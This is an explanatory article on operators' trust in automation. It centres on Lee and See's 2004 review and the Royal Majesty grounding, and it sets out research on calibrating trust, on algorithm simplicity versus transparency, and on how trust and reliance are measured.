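# Trust in automation: does making an algorithm simpler or more transparent raise operator trust?

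## What is an operator's trust in automation, and how does it differ from reliance?

Trust in automation is a subject in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Researchers examine when people depend on a machine that acts or advises on their behalf, and whether they are right to do so. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines automation as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. Examples include an autopilot and a program that flags suspicious payments. The operator is the person who supervises or uses the automation and can accept or override what it does.

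Interest in the subject grew out of failures, and Lee and See begin with several. In one, the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came apart about 52 minutes after departure. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from heading and speed alone and does not account for wind and current pushing the ship sideways. The autopilot's makers had not programmed it to detect the switch, so it kept steering while the ship drifted west. The ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where the officers thought they were. None of the 1,509 people aboard was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

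The crew missed the error for more than 34 hours according to the NTSB (Lee and See give 24), even though they had ways to catch it. A second navigation system, which used land-based radio stations, showed the correct position near the shoal. Lookouts reported red lights that did not belong on the route, and later blue and white water ahead. The officers plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, but they copied the figures from the same GPS receiver. The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge among the probable causes, along with poor training, poor equipment design and the second officer's failure to act on the warning signs. Its investigators thought that after three and a half years of accurate GPS, the officers may have seen no need for a second source.

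Paper mills supplied the opposite case, in which operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Lee and See take this example from a 1988 book by the social scientist Shoshana Zuboff, who studied American workplaces as they computerised. Management Today's *I wouldn’t bank on IT* (1988), a review of the book, describes a "crisis of trust" at the three pulp mills that Zuboff visited. Workers who used to walk the floor now sat at screens, unsure what the symbols meant or what pressing a button did.

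Lee and See call the ship's kind of failure "misuse", which means relying on automation when one should not. The mills are a case of "disuse", which means rejecting automation that one should rely on. Both words describe reliance, which is the behaviour of using automation or following its advice. Trust is a state of mind that may or may not be the reason for that behaviour.

### Trust as an attitude and as a willingness

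Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that an agent "will help achieve" his or her goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. The definition therefore excludes someone who knows exactly what a machine will do or who loses nothing when it fails.

Organisational researchers had already settled on a slightly different definition. In *An integrative model of organizational trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) described trust as one party's willingness "to be vulnerable" to another's actions, whether or not the first can monitor or control the second. Lee and See acknowledge this as the most widely accepted definition. Under this definition, trust is an intention, which is closer to action than an attitude is.

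*Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) gives the example of a driver who says she trusts her navigation system to find the best route at rush hour but stays on her usual road. She trusts the system by Lee and See's definition but not, at least on this trip, by the 1995 definition. Wisniewski and colleagues reconcile the two definitions through perceived risk, a term they use more broadly than usual to include whatever the driver expects to gain or lose without the system's help. If she thinks her usual road will get her to work on time, her good opinion of the system will not be enough to make her use it.

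For a question about operators, trust is better defined as the attitude. Zuboff met people who trusted a machine but did not use it and others who used one they did not trust, and this definition allows for both.

### From trust to reliance

Lee and See base the link between trust and reliance on the work of the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, who arranged beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour in a chain. Suppose an officer believes that the autopilot held its course all last week. This belief shapes his attitude, which includes feeling comfortable leaving the ship to the autopilot. He forms an intention to leave it engaged tonight, based on this attitude and other considerations, and acts on that intention if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude in this chain and reliance is the behaviour, so anything that affects the steps between them can make an operator's reliance differ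 from his trust.

Self-confidence is the best studied of these influences. In experiments that Lee ran with Neville Moray on a simulated pasteurisation plant, operators tended to use manual control when they had high confidence in their own skill and low trust in the automatic controller, and to use the controller when they had low confidence and high trust. Confidence does not always match skill. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens in which participants had more confidence in themselves than in the automation, even though its performance was derived from their own and was exactly as good.

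People who have several tasks at once tend to miss the failures of a highly reliable machine, while people whose only job is to watch it catch nearly all of them. Experienced pilots showed the same pattern. One interpretation is that busy people come to trust the machine too much. Moray suggested instead that they divide their attention sensibly between a machine that seldom fails and tasks that need them now. Only the first explanation depends on trust, and the missed failures alone can't show which one is right.

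An operator may trust a controller and intend to engage it, but still not rely on it because they don't have the seconds needed to set it up.

Two of the office workers' stories in *Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work* (Zuboff, 1981) show how poorly people's use of a system can match their trust in it. A bank installed a system to do routine credit calculations for its analysts, but six months later none of the twenty analysts had used it. They felt that it encroached on their "brain" work, and one asked why he should let it do his thinking for him. Their reason had little to do with accuracy, so they left the system unused without any evident distrust of it. A data analyst at another large bank had almost no trust in the system that supplied her figures, but her job required her to use it. She kept parallel records and reworked most of the calculations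 by hand, so a report took almost twice as long as it should have.

Reliance also affects trust, because people learn about a machine largely by using it. An operator who switches a pump controller off cannot see how well it would have done. Lee and See suggest this is one reason trust does not fully recover after a fault, even when the controller works properly again. A small early difference in trust can also grow if one operator tries the controller, sees it work and trusts it more, while another never tries it.

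### How well trust fits the machine

More trust is better only if the automation is capable enough to justify it. Lee and See judge trust by how well it matches what the automation can do, and they describe the match with three terms: calibration, resolution and specificity.

Suppose an aid on a ship's bridge identifies objects on the water. It is right 90% of the time by day and 60% by night, and it makes half of its identifications in each. An officer working alone is right 70% of the time, day or night, and knows it. She follows the aid whenever she expects it to be more accurate than she is. We can express her trust as the percentage of the aid's answers that she expects to be right. Four officers with different levels of trust would perform as follows.

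| Trust by day | Trust by night | What the officer does | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | Follows the aid by day, overrides it by night | 80% |
| 75% | 75% | Always follows the aid | 75% |
| 78% | 72% | Always follows the aid | 75% |
| 65% | 35% | Never follows the aid | 70% |

Calibration is how closely trust matches capability. The trust of the officer in the top row is well calibrated at all hours. The trust of the officer in the bottom row is 25 points too low both by day and by night, which Lee and See call distrust. As a result, she goes without the aid's help in daylight, when she needs it to reach 80%. Trust that exceeds capability is overtrust.

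Resolution is how finely trust separates different levels of capability. The officer whose trust is 78% by day and 72% after dark has noticed that the aid gets worse at night, but her trust falls by only 6 points when its accuracy falls by 30. The distrustful officer has perfect resolution because her trust falls by the full 30 points, even though it is too low both by day and after dark.

Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular time or a particular part of the machine. The officer whose trust stays at 75% around the clock matches the aid's long-run average exactly, but she still misuses it every night because her trust lacks temporal specificity. Functional specificity concerns the machine's parts. If the same aid also estimates distances, and does so equally well in the dark, an officer with high functional specificity will doubt its identifications at dusk but still trust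 its distance estimates.

Operators seem to adjust their trust to differences between parts of a system better than to changes over time. Lee and See report that a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. Trust responds to changes over time with a lag. The largest drop comes immediately after a fault, but the fault continues to affect trust for a while, and trust recovers gradually.

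The table also shows why a designer should be wary of raising trust for its own sake. If a redesign added 15 points to every officer's trust, capped at 100%, without changing the aid, the distrustful officer would start following the aid by day, and that officer's performance would rise to 80%. But the officer whose trust was already correct would start following the aid at night as well, and that officer's performance would fall to 75%.

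### Simplicity, transparency and explanation

Many proposals for improving this match aim to improve the operator's understanding of the machine. They tend to mix up simplicity, transparency and explanation, which should be kept distinct. Simplicity is a property of the algorithm itself, such as having few inputs or one plain rule. Transparency is information given to the operator about what the automation is doing and why, however complicated the algorithm is. An explanation is a stated reason for one particular output.

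A thermostat that turns on the heating below 18 degrees is simple. It is still simple inside a sealed, unmarked box, but nobody in the room can tell what it does. A label stating the rule makes it more transparent, and a screen that reads "heating on because the room is at 17 degrees" explains why the heating is on. Adding a screen to a model with millions of adjustable numbers does not make the model simple, but its designers can still show operators its inputs, its past errors or its confidence in an answer.

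*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) defines transparency as how well the operator can understand what the automation is doing and why, and treats the algorithm's simplicity as one feature of transparency. This is reasonable, since a simple rule is easier to explain. But a researcher who both simplifies an algorithm and explains it to participants in the same experiment cannot tell which change affected their trust.

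A simple alarm rule on the Royal Majesty failed to warn its officers. The alarm was set to sound if the GPS position and the autopilot's own estimate differed by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver had switched to dead reckoning, both positions came from the same heading and speed sensors, so they agreed and the alarm stayed silent. The NTSB thought it likely that the officers did not know of this limitation. The bridge equipment did show the fault, but only as two short codes in very small characters on the receiver, in a chart room behind the main console, after an alarm that lasted one second. The console itself looked no different. The equipment was transparent if that means displaying the fault, but not if it means informing the officer on watch, and trust depends on what reaches the officer.

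### How researchers measure trust

Trust is an attitude and can't be observed directly, so researchers usually measure it by asking people about it. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, a paper on explainable AI (XAI), point to a well-known 12-item questionnaire by Jian, Bisantz and Drury. Researchers add up or average a person's answers to score their trust in the system.

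Reliance can be observed directly. The plainest measure is agreement, the share of cases in which a person's decision matches the machine's advice. It has an obvious weakness, which is that the person might have decided the same way alone. Weight of advice deals with this by recording an estimate before the advice arrives:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

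If someone values a house at 100, sees the machine's estimate of 140 and revises her own to 110, her weight of advice is 0.25, because she moved a quarter of the way toward the machine's estimate. In studies of control rooms and cockpits, where the machine performs the task instead of giving advice, researchers can record when operators switch to manual control.

Results are hard to compare when researchers use "trust" for both an attitude and a behaviour. Scharowski and colleagues compare two experiments from 2019 that both set out to measure trust. Lai and Tan counted how often people followed a machine's predictions, and reported that trust rose when people saw explanations. Cheng and colleagues used a survey scale, and reported that explanations did not change trust. These findings may not contradict each other, because Lai and Tan measured behaviour and Cheng and colleagues measured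 an attitude.

Trust and reliance diverge partly because self-confidence, workload and time affect reliance without passing through trust, as described above. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, lists accuracy, task difficulty and prior experience alongside trust among the factors that contribute to people's dependence on automation that is always present. Trust and reliance also diverge partly because they are measured differently. A questionnaire score can change by a single point, whereas a decision to accept or reject advice is all or nothing. Wisniewski and colleagues observe that a change in perception too small for a questionnaire to register can change such a decision. The reverse should also be true, so a large change in the score may not alter any decision if it never crosses the point at which the person would act differently.

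In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed experiments that measured both trust and reliance, which they call dependence, and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. Pharmer and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the review, summarise the result more strongly, saying that there was no significant correlation and that people who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. Patton and Wickens also found that, in experiments that varied the automation's reliability, more reliable automation raised both trust and dependence, but the effect on trust was over twice as large.

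Individual experiments can show a closer link. When Pharmer and colleagues compared questionnaire answers with how often people followed a ship-navigation aid, the correlations ran from 0.45 to 0.67. But a correlation of 0.45 means that differences in trust account for only about a fifth of the differences in compliance. The participants also answered the questionnaire only once, at the end of the session, after making 40 decisions.

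Lee and Moray's older work on the pasteurisation plant seems to conflict with Patton and Wickens's finding. In that work, an equation that followed operators over time accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variation in their reliance. But Patton and Wickens's correlation compares different people. More trusting people may not rely more on the machine than others do, even if each person relies on it less after losing some trust. People also differ in how confident they are in their own skill and in how they use a rating scale, and both differences affect a comparison between people. Higher trust ratings after a design change therefore don't show that operators will use the machine more, let alone that they will use it at the right moments.

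## What did Lee and See say about algorithms that operators can understand?

An operator's trust in automation depends on what she knows or assumes about it. Lee and See sort this information into three kinds, which they call the bases of trust. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliable it has been. Process is how it works, particularly whether its algorithms suit the situation and can achieve the operator's goals. Purpose is why the designers built it and whether the operator is using it as they intended.

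In *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots*, Sanneman and Shah (2020) give examples for a factory robot. A worker has performance information if he knows that the robot puts items in the right place 90% of the time. He has process information if he knows that it picks what to move from programmed schedules and can't move anything else. He has purpose information if he knows that its designers built it to lift parts of up to 10 kg but not to sense whether he is in its way, facts he could not have worked out from the 90% success rate.

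Lee and See adapted these bases from research on trust between people. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, had concluded that people judge each other on ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability means having the skills for the job, and Lee and See match it to performance. Integrity means keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable, and they match it to process. Benevolence means having motives that agree with the trusting person's own, and they match it to purpose. Because a machine has no motives, they consider its designers' motives instead. Operators will tend to trust automation to do what its designers built it for, provided someone has told them what that is.

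People also reason from one basis for trust to another. An officer who has watched an autopilot hold its course in all weather may infer that it corrects for wind. If she knows that it corrects for wind, she can estimate how it will perform in a gale she has never sailed through. She can also guess that its algorithm doesn't deal with narrow channels if she knows that its designers meant it for the open ocean. Lee and See expect trust to suffer when such inferences conflict with each other or with what the operator sees. They also report that trust with several bases tends to be more stable than trust with one.

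Process information is most useful in new situations, because a record of performance covers only situations that have already occurred. The officers of the Royal Majesty probably did not know how their position alarm worked, so they could not foresee the case in which it would stay silent.

### Two conditions for trust

On process, Lee and See write that operators tend to trust automation if its algorithms "can be understood and seem capable" of doing what the operator needs at the time. The operator has to be able to understand the algorithm and also think that it will do the job.

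Suppose a ship's autopilot has two modes. The heading mode follows one rule, to keep the compass reading at the value the officer has set, and ignores any current that pushes the ship sideways. The track mode is more complicated. It estimates the current from several sensors, then steers to one side to offset it. The ship is doing 10 knots, and the officer on watch wants to keep it in the middle of a channel 600 metres wide.

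| Can she understand the mode? | Does it seem able to keep the ship in the channel? | Example | Her likely trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Heading mode with no wind or current | High |
| Yes | No | Heading mode with a two-knot current across the channel | Low |
| No | Yes | Track mode, after many successful trips through this channel | Often high |
| No | No | Track mode on its first trip, pointing the bow 12 degrees to one side for no reason she can see | Low |

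Lee and See's sentence covers only the top row, and the other rows follow from the rest of their account. A two-knot current would carry the ship from the middle of the channel to its edge in about five minutes. An officer who understands the heading mode can work this out in advance, so she should trust it less than a colleague who knows only that it has always worked in still water. Only the current has changed; the rule is as simple as before, and she understands it just as well.

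Operators can also trust automation that they do not understand. Lee and See's statement allows for this, because they wrote "if" and not "only if". An officer may trust the track mode because of its record alone. Her trust may be well calibrated, but she will have little basis for judging the mode if a sensor fails.

In the bottom row, an explanation could both raise trust and improve it. At 10 knots, pointing about 12 degrees into the current keeps the ship in the channel. If the officer could see the mode's estimate of the current, she would have a reason to leave the mode engaged. So understanding an algorithm should raise trust in it when it is good but looks wrong, and lower trust when it is bad but looks right.

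The word "seem" also matters because operators can be mistaken about what an algorithm can do. An officer who wrongly believes that the heading mode corrects for currents will trust it in the channel, and the ship will leave the channel. In this sentence, Lee and See predict when operators will trust automation, whether or not that trust is justified.

Kelly, Boardman and colleagues (2003) give a similar pair of conditions for air traffic control in *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a review for the European agency EUROCONTROL. They discuss an alert that warns controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft. Controllers knew the alert had reliability problems but had come to accept it and rely on it. Kelly and colleagues concluded that controllers will trust automation so long as they understand its limitations and can clearly see the benefits of using it. They based this on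 a survey of attitudes and did not test what happens when only one condition holds.

### Where the idea came from

Lee and See cite no experiment in which researchers made an algorithm easier to understand and then measured trust. Their account of process draws on earlier concepts and on an analogy with trust between people.

Lee and See compare process to "understandability", one of seven attributes of trust listed by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. Kelly and colleagues date the list to 1988. Sheridan restates it in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation* (2019): reliability, usefulness, robustness, understandability, explication of intent, familiarity and dependence. He defines understandability as the automation revealing how and why it is doing what it is doing, and usefulness as its ability to do what matters most. Lee and See's process basis therefore combines understandability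 and usefulness, which Sheridan lists separately.

Sheridan's own example of poor understandability is an espresso machine with badly written instructions or labels, which the buyer returns in disgust because he can't get it to work. His problem differs from the officer's because he doesn't know how to operate the machine, and a simpler algorithm behind the same labels would not help him.

Lee and See also draw on Zuboff's fieldwork, which they read as showing that workers' trust in new technology depended first on trial and error, then on understanding how the technology operated, and finally on faith. Understanding could mean knowing what physical thing a symbol on the screen stood for. In Management Today's account of the pulp mills, an engineer explained that an operator who sees a dash on the screen must relate it to a room full of pulp, 25 feet square and 24 feet high. An operator can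 learn this without knowing how the controller makes its decisions.

Zuboff's sequence resembles a 1985 model of close relationships by the psychologists Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, in which people first find a partner predictable, then dependable, and eventually have faith in that partner. In 1987 Muir, a doctoral student in Neville Moray's group at Toronto, proposed that trust in machines develops in the same order. Two experiments with a simulated process plant, which Muir and Moray reported in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), did not fully support her proposal. According to Lee and See, the experiments showed that faith could come first, because operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose trusted its purpose from the start. Lee and See concluded that trust develops from whatever information people have, rather than through the bases in a fixed order. An operator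 can therefore trust an algorithm without first understanding it.

Muir and Moray also found that operators' trust ratings depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. This supports the condition about capability more than the one about understanding.

The terms performance, process and purpose come from a 1992 paper by Lee and Moray. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and rated their trust on a separate scale for each basis. How well the plant was running affected the performance ratings more than the other two. Whether the plant had a fault affected the process ratings most. Participants seem to have inferred from a fault that something was wrong with how the controllers worked. But they were responding to what the plant did, so the study doesn't show whether they would have trusted a more understandable controller more. Lee's 1992 dissertation, *Trust,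 self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, describes four experiments with a similar simulated plant. He examined how operators responded to transient and continuous faults, how they divided the work with the automatic controllers, and what information they monitored. He did not set out to compare simple algorithms with complicated ones.

Lee and See also report that when a controller has a permanent fault, trust falls until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it. A small fault with unpredictable results lowers trust more than a large error that is always the same. Both findings suggest that people value knowing what a machine will do next, but they can often learn this by watching it. An operator who notices that a pump always runs a little fast can correct for it without knowing anything about its algorithm.

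The rest of the support comes from research on trust between people. Lee and See tabulate fourteen earlier works on the bases of trust, and only Zuboff's is about people and machines. It is also the only one whose entry under process is "understanding". The other entries there include integrity, openness, discreetness and tactfulness. Tactfulness has no obvious counterpart in an automated controller, and we can be sure of a colleague's integrity without knowing how she thinks. The finding that people trust those with integrity therefore gives little support to the claim that operators trust algorithms they can understand.

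Lee and See warn that the analogy has limits. Two people can each be aware of how much the other trusts them, and this affects how they behave. Lee and See describe an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) in which participants could hand over a pump in a simulated plant either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator. The same controller ran the pump in both cases. Participants were more likely to hand over to the supposed person if they thought others saw them as untrustworthy, but this made no difference when they knew they were dealing with a machine. Trust fell quickly in both cases when the controller did worse. The analogy therefore seems safer for reactions to poor performance than for decisions to delegate. The experiment did not test whether understanding how a partner works has the same effect for machines as for people.

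### The design advice

Lee and See call their guidance for designers "tentative". They argue that appropriate trust depends on how well designers convey the automation's capabilities to its users. Designers can do this by making the algorithms "simpler or by revealing their operation more clearly". The second option lets designers keep a complicated algorithm if they can show operators enough of how it works.

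Lee and See then make seven recommendations, the first of which is to design for appropriate trust, not greater trust. Two of the others concern process. One is to simplify the algorithm to make it more understandable. On the ship, the designers might have the track mode use GPS alone instead of combining several sensors. The other is to show intermediate results in a form that operators can comprehend. The designers might display the estimated current next to the steering correction. If the screen showed a current of two knots while the buoys outside showed slack water, the officer would know which step had gone wrong, which she could not tell from the heading alone.

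Lee and See also recommend that designers show the automation's past performance and, elsewhere, that they show how it varies with the situation. The officer needs to know how well the track mode works in narrow channels, which an average over every voyage could hide. They also recommend showing the automation's purpose and range of applications in terms that relate to the users' goals. One example would be a notice that the track mode is not for harbour approaches.

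Lee and See recommend training that covers all three bases of trust: how reliable the automation is likely to be, what mechanisms govern its behaviour and how its designers intended people to use it. They cite a study from 2000 in which training made air traffic controllers' trust in decision aids more appropriate when the aids' reliability depended on the situation. They also caution that human-like features, such as a synthetic voice, may lead people to expect abilities that the automation does not have.

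Simplifying the algorithm is one of several recommendations, and its stated aim is to help operators understand it. Lee and See think designers must not only supply information but also suit it to the ways people form trust, which include analysis, comparison with familiar cases, and feeling.

### Trustworthy and trustable automation

Simplifying an algorithm can make it less capable. Lee and See call automation trustworthy if it performs efficiently and reliably, and they note that this sometimes takes very complex algorithms that people find extremely hard to understand. They call automation trustable if it helps people match their trust to its capabilities. A designer may be unable to maximise both trustworthiness and trustability, and Lee and See suggest that simpler, less capable automation may sometimes be the better choice.

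This makes sense because the outcome depends on the operator as well as the machine. Suppose the track mode keeps to the channel better than the heading mode on average, but occasionally fails in ways the officer can't recognise. She will sometimes leave it engaged when it is wrong and sometimes take over when it is right. She knows that the heading mode fails exactly when there is a current across the channel, and she can steer by hand at those times. If she steers well, the ship may do better with the heading mode.

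Lee and See do not estimate how often this happens. They say the trade-off needs research, including on the extent to which better displays and training could reduce it. If an officer can learn to recognise the track mode's failures from a good display, the designer has much less reason to settle for the heading mode.

The case for simpler automation also assumes that someone can intervene. Sheridan's example is the automatic shutdown in a nuclear power plant, which instantly drops control rods into the reactor without human intervention. Reliability is critical there, and he considers nearly all other attributes of trust irrelevant. Making the shutdown less reliable so that operators could understand it more easily would gain nothing, though the engineers who check it may still prefer a simple design. Lee and See similarly recommend giving automation final authority over some time-critical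 decisions.

### How the shortened claim differs

Lee and See predicted that operators tend to trust automation if they can understand its algorithms and the algorithms seem capable. They also advised simplifying algorithms or revealing their operation so that trust will be appropriate. The claim that simplicity and transparency raise trust combines the method from the advice with the outcome from the prediction, and leaves out perceived capability. On that claim, the officer who learns that the heading mode ignores currents should trust it more. Lee and See's account implies that she should trust it less in the channel, and that the designers were right to tell her.

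The shortened claim also replaces "appropriate" trust with "more" trust. Sanneman and Shah note that researchers often give increased trust as a motivation for explainable AI and explainable robots. Citing Lee and See, they argue that explanations should instead help people match their trust to what the system can do.

A researcher can test the shortened claim by comparing average trust with and without an explanation. To test Lee and See's advice, she also needs to know when the automation was right. Suppose an aid is right half the time, and an explanation raises trust by 10 points when the aid is right and lowers it by 10 points when it is wrong. Average trust stays the same, so the explanation appears to have no effect, even though it changed trust in the way Lee and See recommended.

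## How could understanding an algorithm change an operator's trust?

Facts about an algorithm affect an operator's trust only after she interprets them. Lee and See describe three ways people do this. An operator can reason analytically from what she knows about how the machine works. She can judge it analogically, by its category, a rule or its reputation. She can also respond affectively, with a feeling about the machine that changes as it meets or fails to meet her expectations.

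### Reasoning, comparison and feeling

The ship's officer took the analytic route when she worked out that a two-knot current would push the ship out of the channel in heading mode. Transparency most obviously helps with this route, because it gives her facts to reason from. But reasoning takes time and attention. Lee and See think theories that treat trust as calculation overstate what people can do, and they cite research in which experts seldom calculated consciously or compared every option. An officer might understand a diagram of the autopilot in a classroom but not use it on a busy night watch.

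The analogical route takes less effort. People trust an engineer they have never met because they know engineers must be educated and regulated. Reputation can also raise trust, even when it is wrong. People normally respond more slowly to an alarm that has given false warnings, but Lee and See describe a 1995 experiment in which gossip counteracted this by understating how often false alarms occurred. Transparency could work through comparison if a designer told the officer that the track mode steers like a swimmer crossing a river, who aims upstream to land straight ahead. She would then expect the bow to point to one side. But she might pick the wrong category, or the category might stop applying. Lee and See warn that trust based on what is normal for a category can collapse in abnormal conditions.

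Lee and See give the most weight to feeling, which they think influences reasoning more than reasoning influences it. Part of their evidence is a 1997 gambling experiment in which healthy participants showed a skin response before making risky choices, and began to avoid those choices before they could recognise them as risky. Patients with damage to the front of the brain did not show the same response to a large loss, and similar patients had gambled much worse in an earlier study. Neither study involved supervising a machine, so Lee and See are making their own inference when they apply the results to trust in automation. Zuboff's fieldwork is more directly relevant, because she interviewed a boiler operator. He told her that he used to judge the furnace by its sounds, smells and the colour of the fire, and that he felt uncomfortable away from them. More precise temperatures on a screen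 might not have removed that discomfort.

Transparency could change how operators feel about automation by changing what they expect it to do. Lee and See report that a mismatch between expectation and behaviour can undermine trust even when the automation performs well. An officer who expects the track mode to turn the bow into the current has no reason for alarm when it does. A display could also undermine trust by reporting so many tiny corrections that a sound autopilot looks unsteady.

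### Trust without understanding

Some features of a display raise trust without showing the operator what the machine can do. Lee and See describe an experiment by Yeh and Wickens in which more realistic images increased people's trust in automation that points out possible targets, and made them rely more on its cues. In another study, pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures. A survey of over 1,400 people found that the credibility of websites depended heavily on things like quick responses, a physical address and photographs of the organisation.

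A simple appearance can also affect trust. Consumers in Finland, Sweden and Iceland all trusted a simple design for an online shop, but their initial trust in a complex design varied substantially between countries. This finding is about how the shop looked, not how its algorithm worked.

According to Lee and See, vivid images and specific cases provoke stronger feelings than abstract data. A designer can use this effect by making a system's appearance reflect its capability. In one experiment, researchers displayed more reliable sources of information at a different brightness from less reliable ones, and participants gave the more reliable sources more weight.

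An explanation might also raise trust simply because it looks competent, even if it has no real content. Researchers who find that trust rose after an explanation therefore need to know whether people used the information in it. Suppose the officer reads that the track mode becomes inaccurate when it loses the GPS signal. If she then trusts the mode more, but trusts it equally with and without a signal, she probably found the explanation reassuring but didn't use the information.

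### How use feeds back into trust

Trust and use form a loop, because an operator who distrusts a machine tends not to use it and so gets little evidence that could raise her trust. The strength of this loop depends on the type of automation. Operators can judge a pump controller only while it is running the pump. But an aid that marks possible targets shows its marks whether or not anyone acts on them, so an operator who distrusts it can still find out that it works well.

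The loop can also keep an operator from noticing faults. Muir and Moray found that operators monitored automation less when they trusted it more, and in the fourth experiment in John Lee's dissertation, operators looked more often at controllers they did not trust. An operator who seldom looks will miss some faults, so her trust may keep growing despite them.

According to Lee and See, automation that is unreliable at the start receives less trust even after it improves, and people who expect perfection may stop using a machine when they find it makes mistakes. Transparency could help with both problems without requiring the operator to understand the algorithm. Designers could show her what a switched-off controller would have done, which would give her evidence of its performance at no risk, and they could tell her the error rate in advance so that the first error would be less of a shock.

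### Faults in a simulated pasteurisation plant

Much of the evidence on how trust changes over time comes from simulated plants. In Lee and Moray's 1992 study, participants ran an orange juice pasteurisation plant for 60 trials over three days. They rated their trust from 1 to 10 after every trial, according to *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023). In some trials, a fault made the plant miss the value the operator had set, by an average of 15%, 20%, 30% or 35%.

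To describe how a fault's effect on trust lingers, Lee and Moray used an equation that Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues write as follows:

T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t)

T is trust, P is the plant's performance and F is the size of the fault. The letter t marks the current trial and t−1 the one before. The last term, a(t), stands for random variation, and the other letters are numbers that the researchers estimated from the ratings. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report, give the estimates. Leaving out the random term and multiplying the constants together, the equation becomes:

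trust = 0.57 × previous trust + 0.062 × performance − 0.013 × previous performance − 0.74 × fault + 0.296 × previous fault

Performance is a percentage of the best possible result, and the four sizes of fault count as 1, 2, 3 and 4. The previous fault has already lowered the previous trust rating, and part of that drop carries over into the current rating. The term for the previous fault is positive, which cancels some of the carried-over drop, so trust recovers faster.

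Suppose performance stays at 80% throughout and trust has settled at 9.1. The largest fault then appears, either for a single trial or permanently. The equation gives these ratings:

| Trial | Fault for one trial | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| First trial with the fault | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Second trial | 8.6 | 5.6 |
| Third trial | 8.8 | 5.4 |
| Fourth trial | 8.9 | 5.2 |
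| Eventually | 9.1 | 5.0 |

After a brief fault, most of the lost trust returns on the next trial, and the rest takes several more. The real operators did not match these figures. Their trust did not recover fully after a repair, and under a permanent fault it fell only until they learned to work around the problem.

The equation has no term for understanding. In it, trust can recover during a permanent fault only if performance improves, and a rise in performance from 80% to 90% would eventually add 1.1 points of trust. Operators who learned to work around a fault may well have got better results. Their trust may therefore have recovered because they knew what was wrong, because the plant was performing better, or both. The experiment was not designed to separate these explanations.

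The equation is also hard to apply elsewhere because, as Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues point out, it needs measures of faults and performance that suit this particular plant. They also note that it is given without a reason for adding the influences on trust together. The influences may not always add up, since Lee and See cite evidence that trust falls steeply once reliability drops below a certain level, estimated at between 60% and 90%.

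A second model, from John Lee's dissertation, predicted how much operators used the plant's three automatic controllers and accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in reliance. It combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's bias towards manual or automatic control, so those percentages do not measure the effect of trust alone. In a further experiment in the dissertation, the model also described operators' behaviour under different faults, and their biases matched their general attitudes to automation.

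### Is an unpredictable fault worse?

Lee and See claim that small unpredictable faults hurt trust more than large constant ones, based partly on Muir and Moray's experiments with a milk pasteurisation plant. The claim matters for Lee and See's advice because an operator who understands a fault can often predict it.

Muir and Moray varied both how accurately a pump followed its instructions and how accurately the display showed the pump's rate. Each could be exact, off by a constant amount or off by a varying amount, giving nine versions of the plant. Any sign of incompetence lowered operators' trust, even one that had no effect on the plant's output. Operators who distrusted one function of a component also came to distrust another of its functions.

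For *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), Jieun Lee rebuilt the plant and repeated the experiment with two groups of twelve students in Japan. The pump ran 10% above the requested rate when its errors were constant, and usually within a few per cent of that rate when they were random. Nobody told the students which errors to expect. Several students let the plant run dry, which left usable results from nine in the first group and ten in the second. Their average trust in the pump, out of 100, was as follows:

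| Condition | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate display | 83 | 84 |
| Display always 10% too high | 79 | 80 |
| Display randomly wrong | 75 | 75 |
| Accurate pump | 80 | 81 |
| Pump always 10% too fast | 76 | 76 |
| Pump randomly wrong | 80 | 81 |

The display results fit the claim about unpredictable faults. Random errors lowered trust by eight or nine points compared with an accurate display, and constant errors lowered it by about four. The pump results do not fit the claim, because the small random error made almost no difference to trust while the larger constant error seemed to lower it, although the differences between pumps were not statistically significant. The pump that always ran fast also lowered operators' performance by about four points in the first group and six in the second, and they may have trusted it less because of these poorer results. A consistent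 error is also predictable only to someone who has noticed the pattern.

Even when the pump worked perfectly, trust was about nine points lower in both groups with an erratic display than with an accurate one. Showing operators more of what a machine is doing can therefore lower their trust in a good machine if the display is poor.

Jieun Lee also tested Muir and Moray's finding that faith in the machine's future behaviour best predicted trust at first. In the first group, the best predictor was instead how much people thought they could count on the pump. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) reports a version of this replication, which casts doubt on the early role that Lee and See gave to faith.

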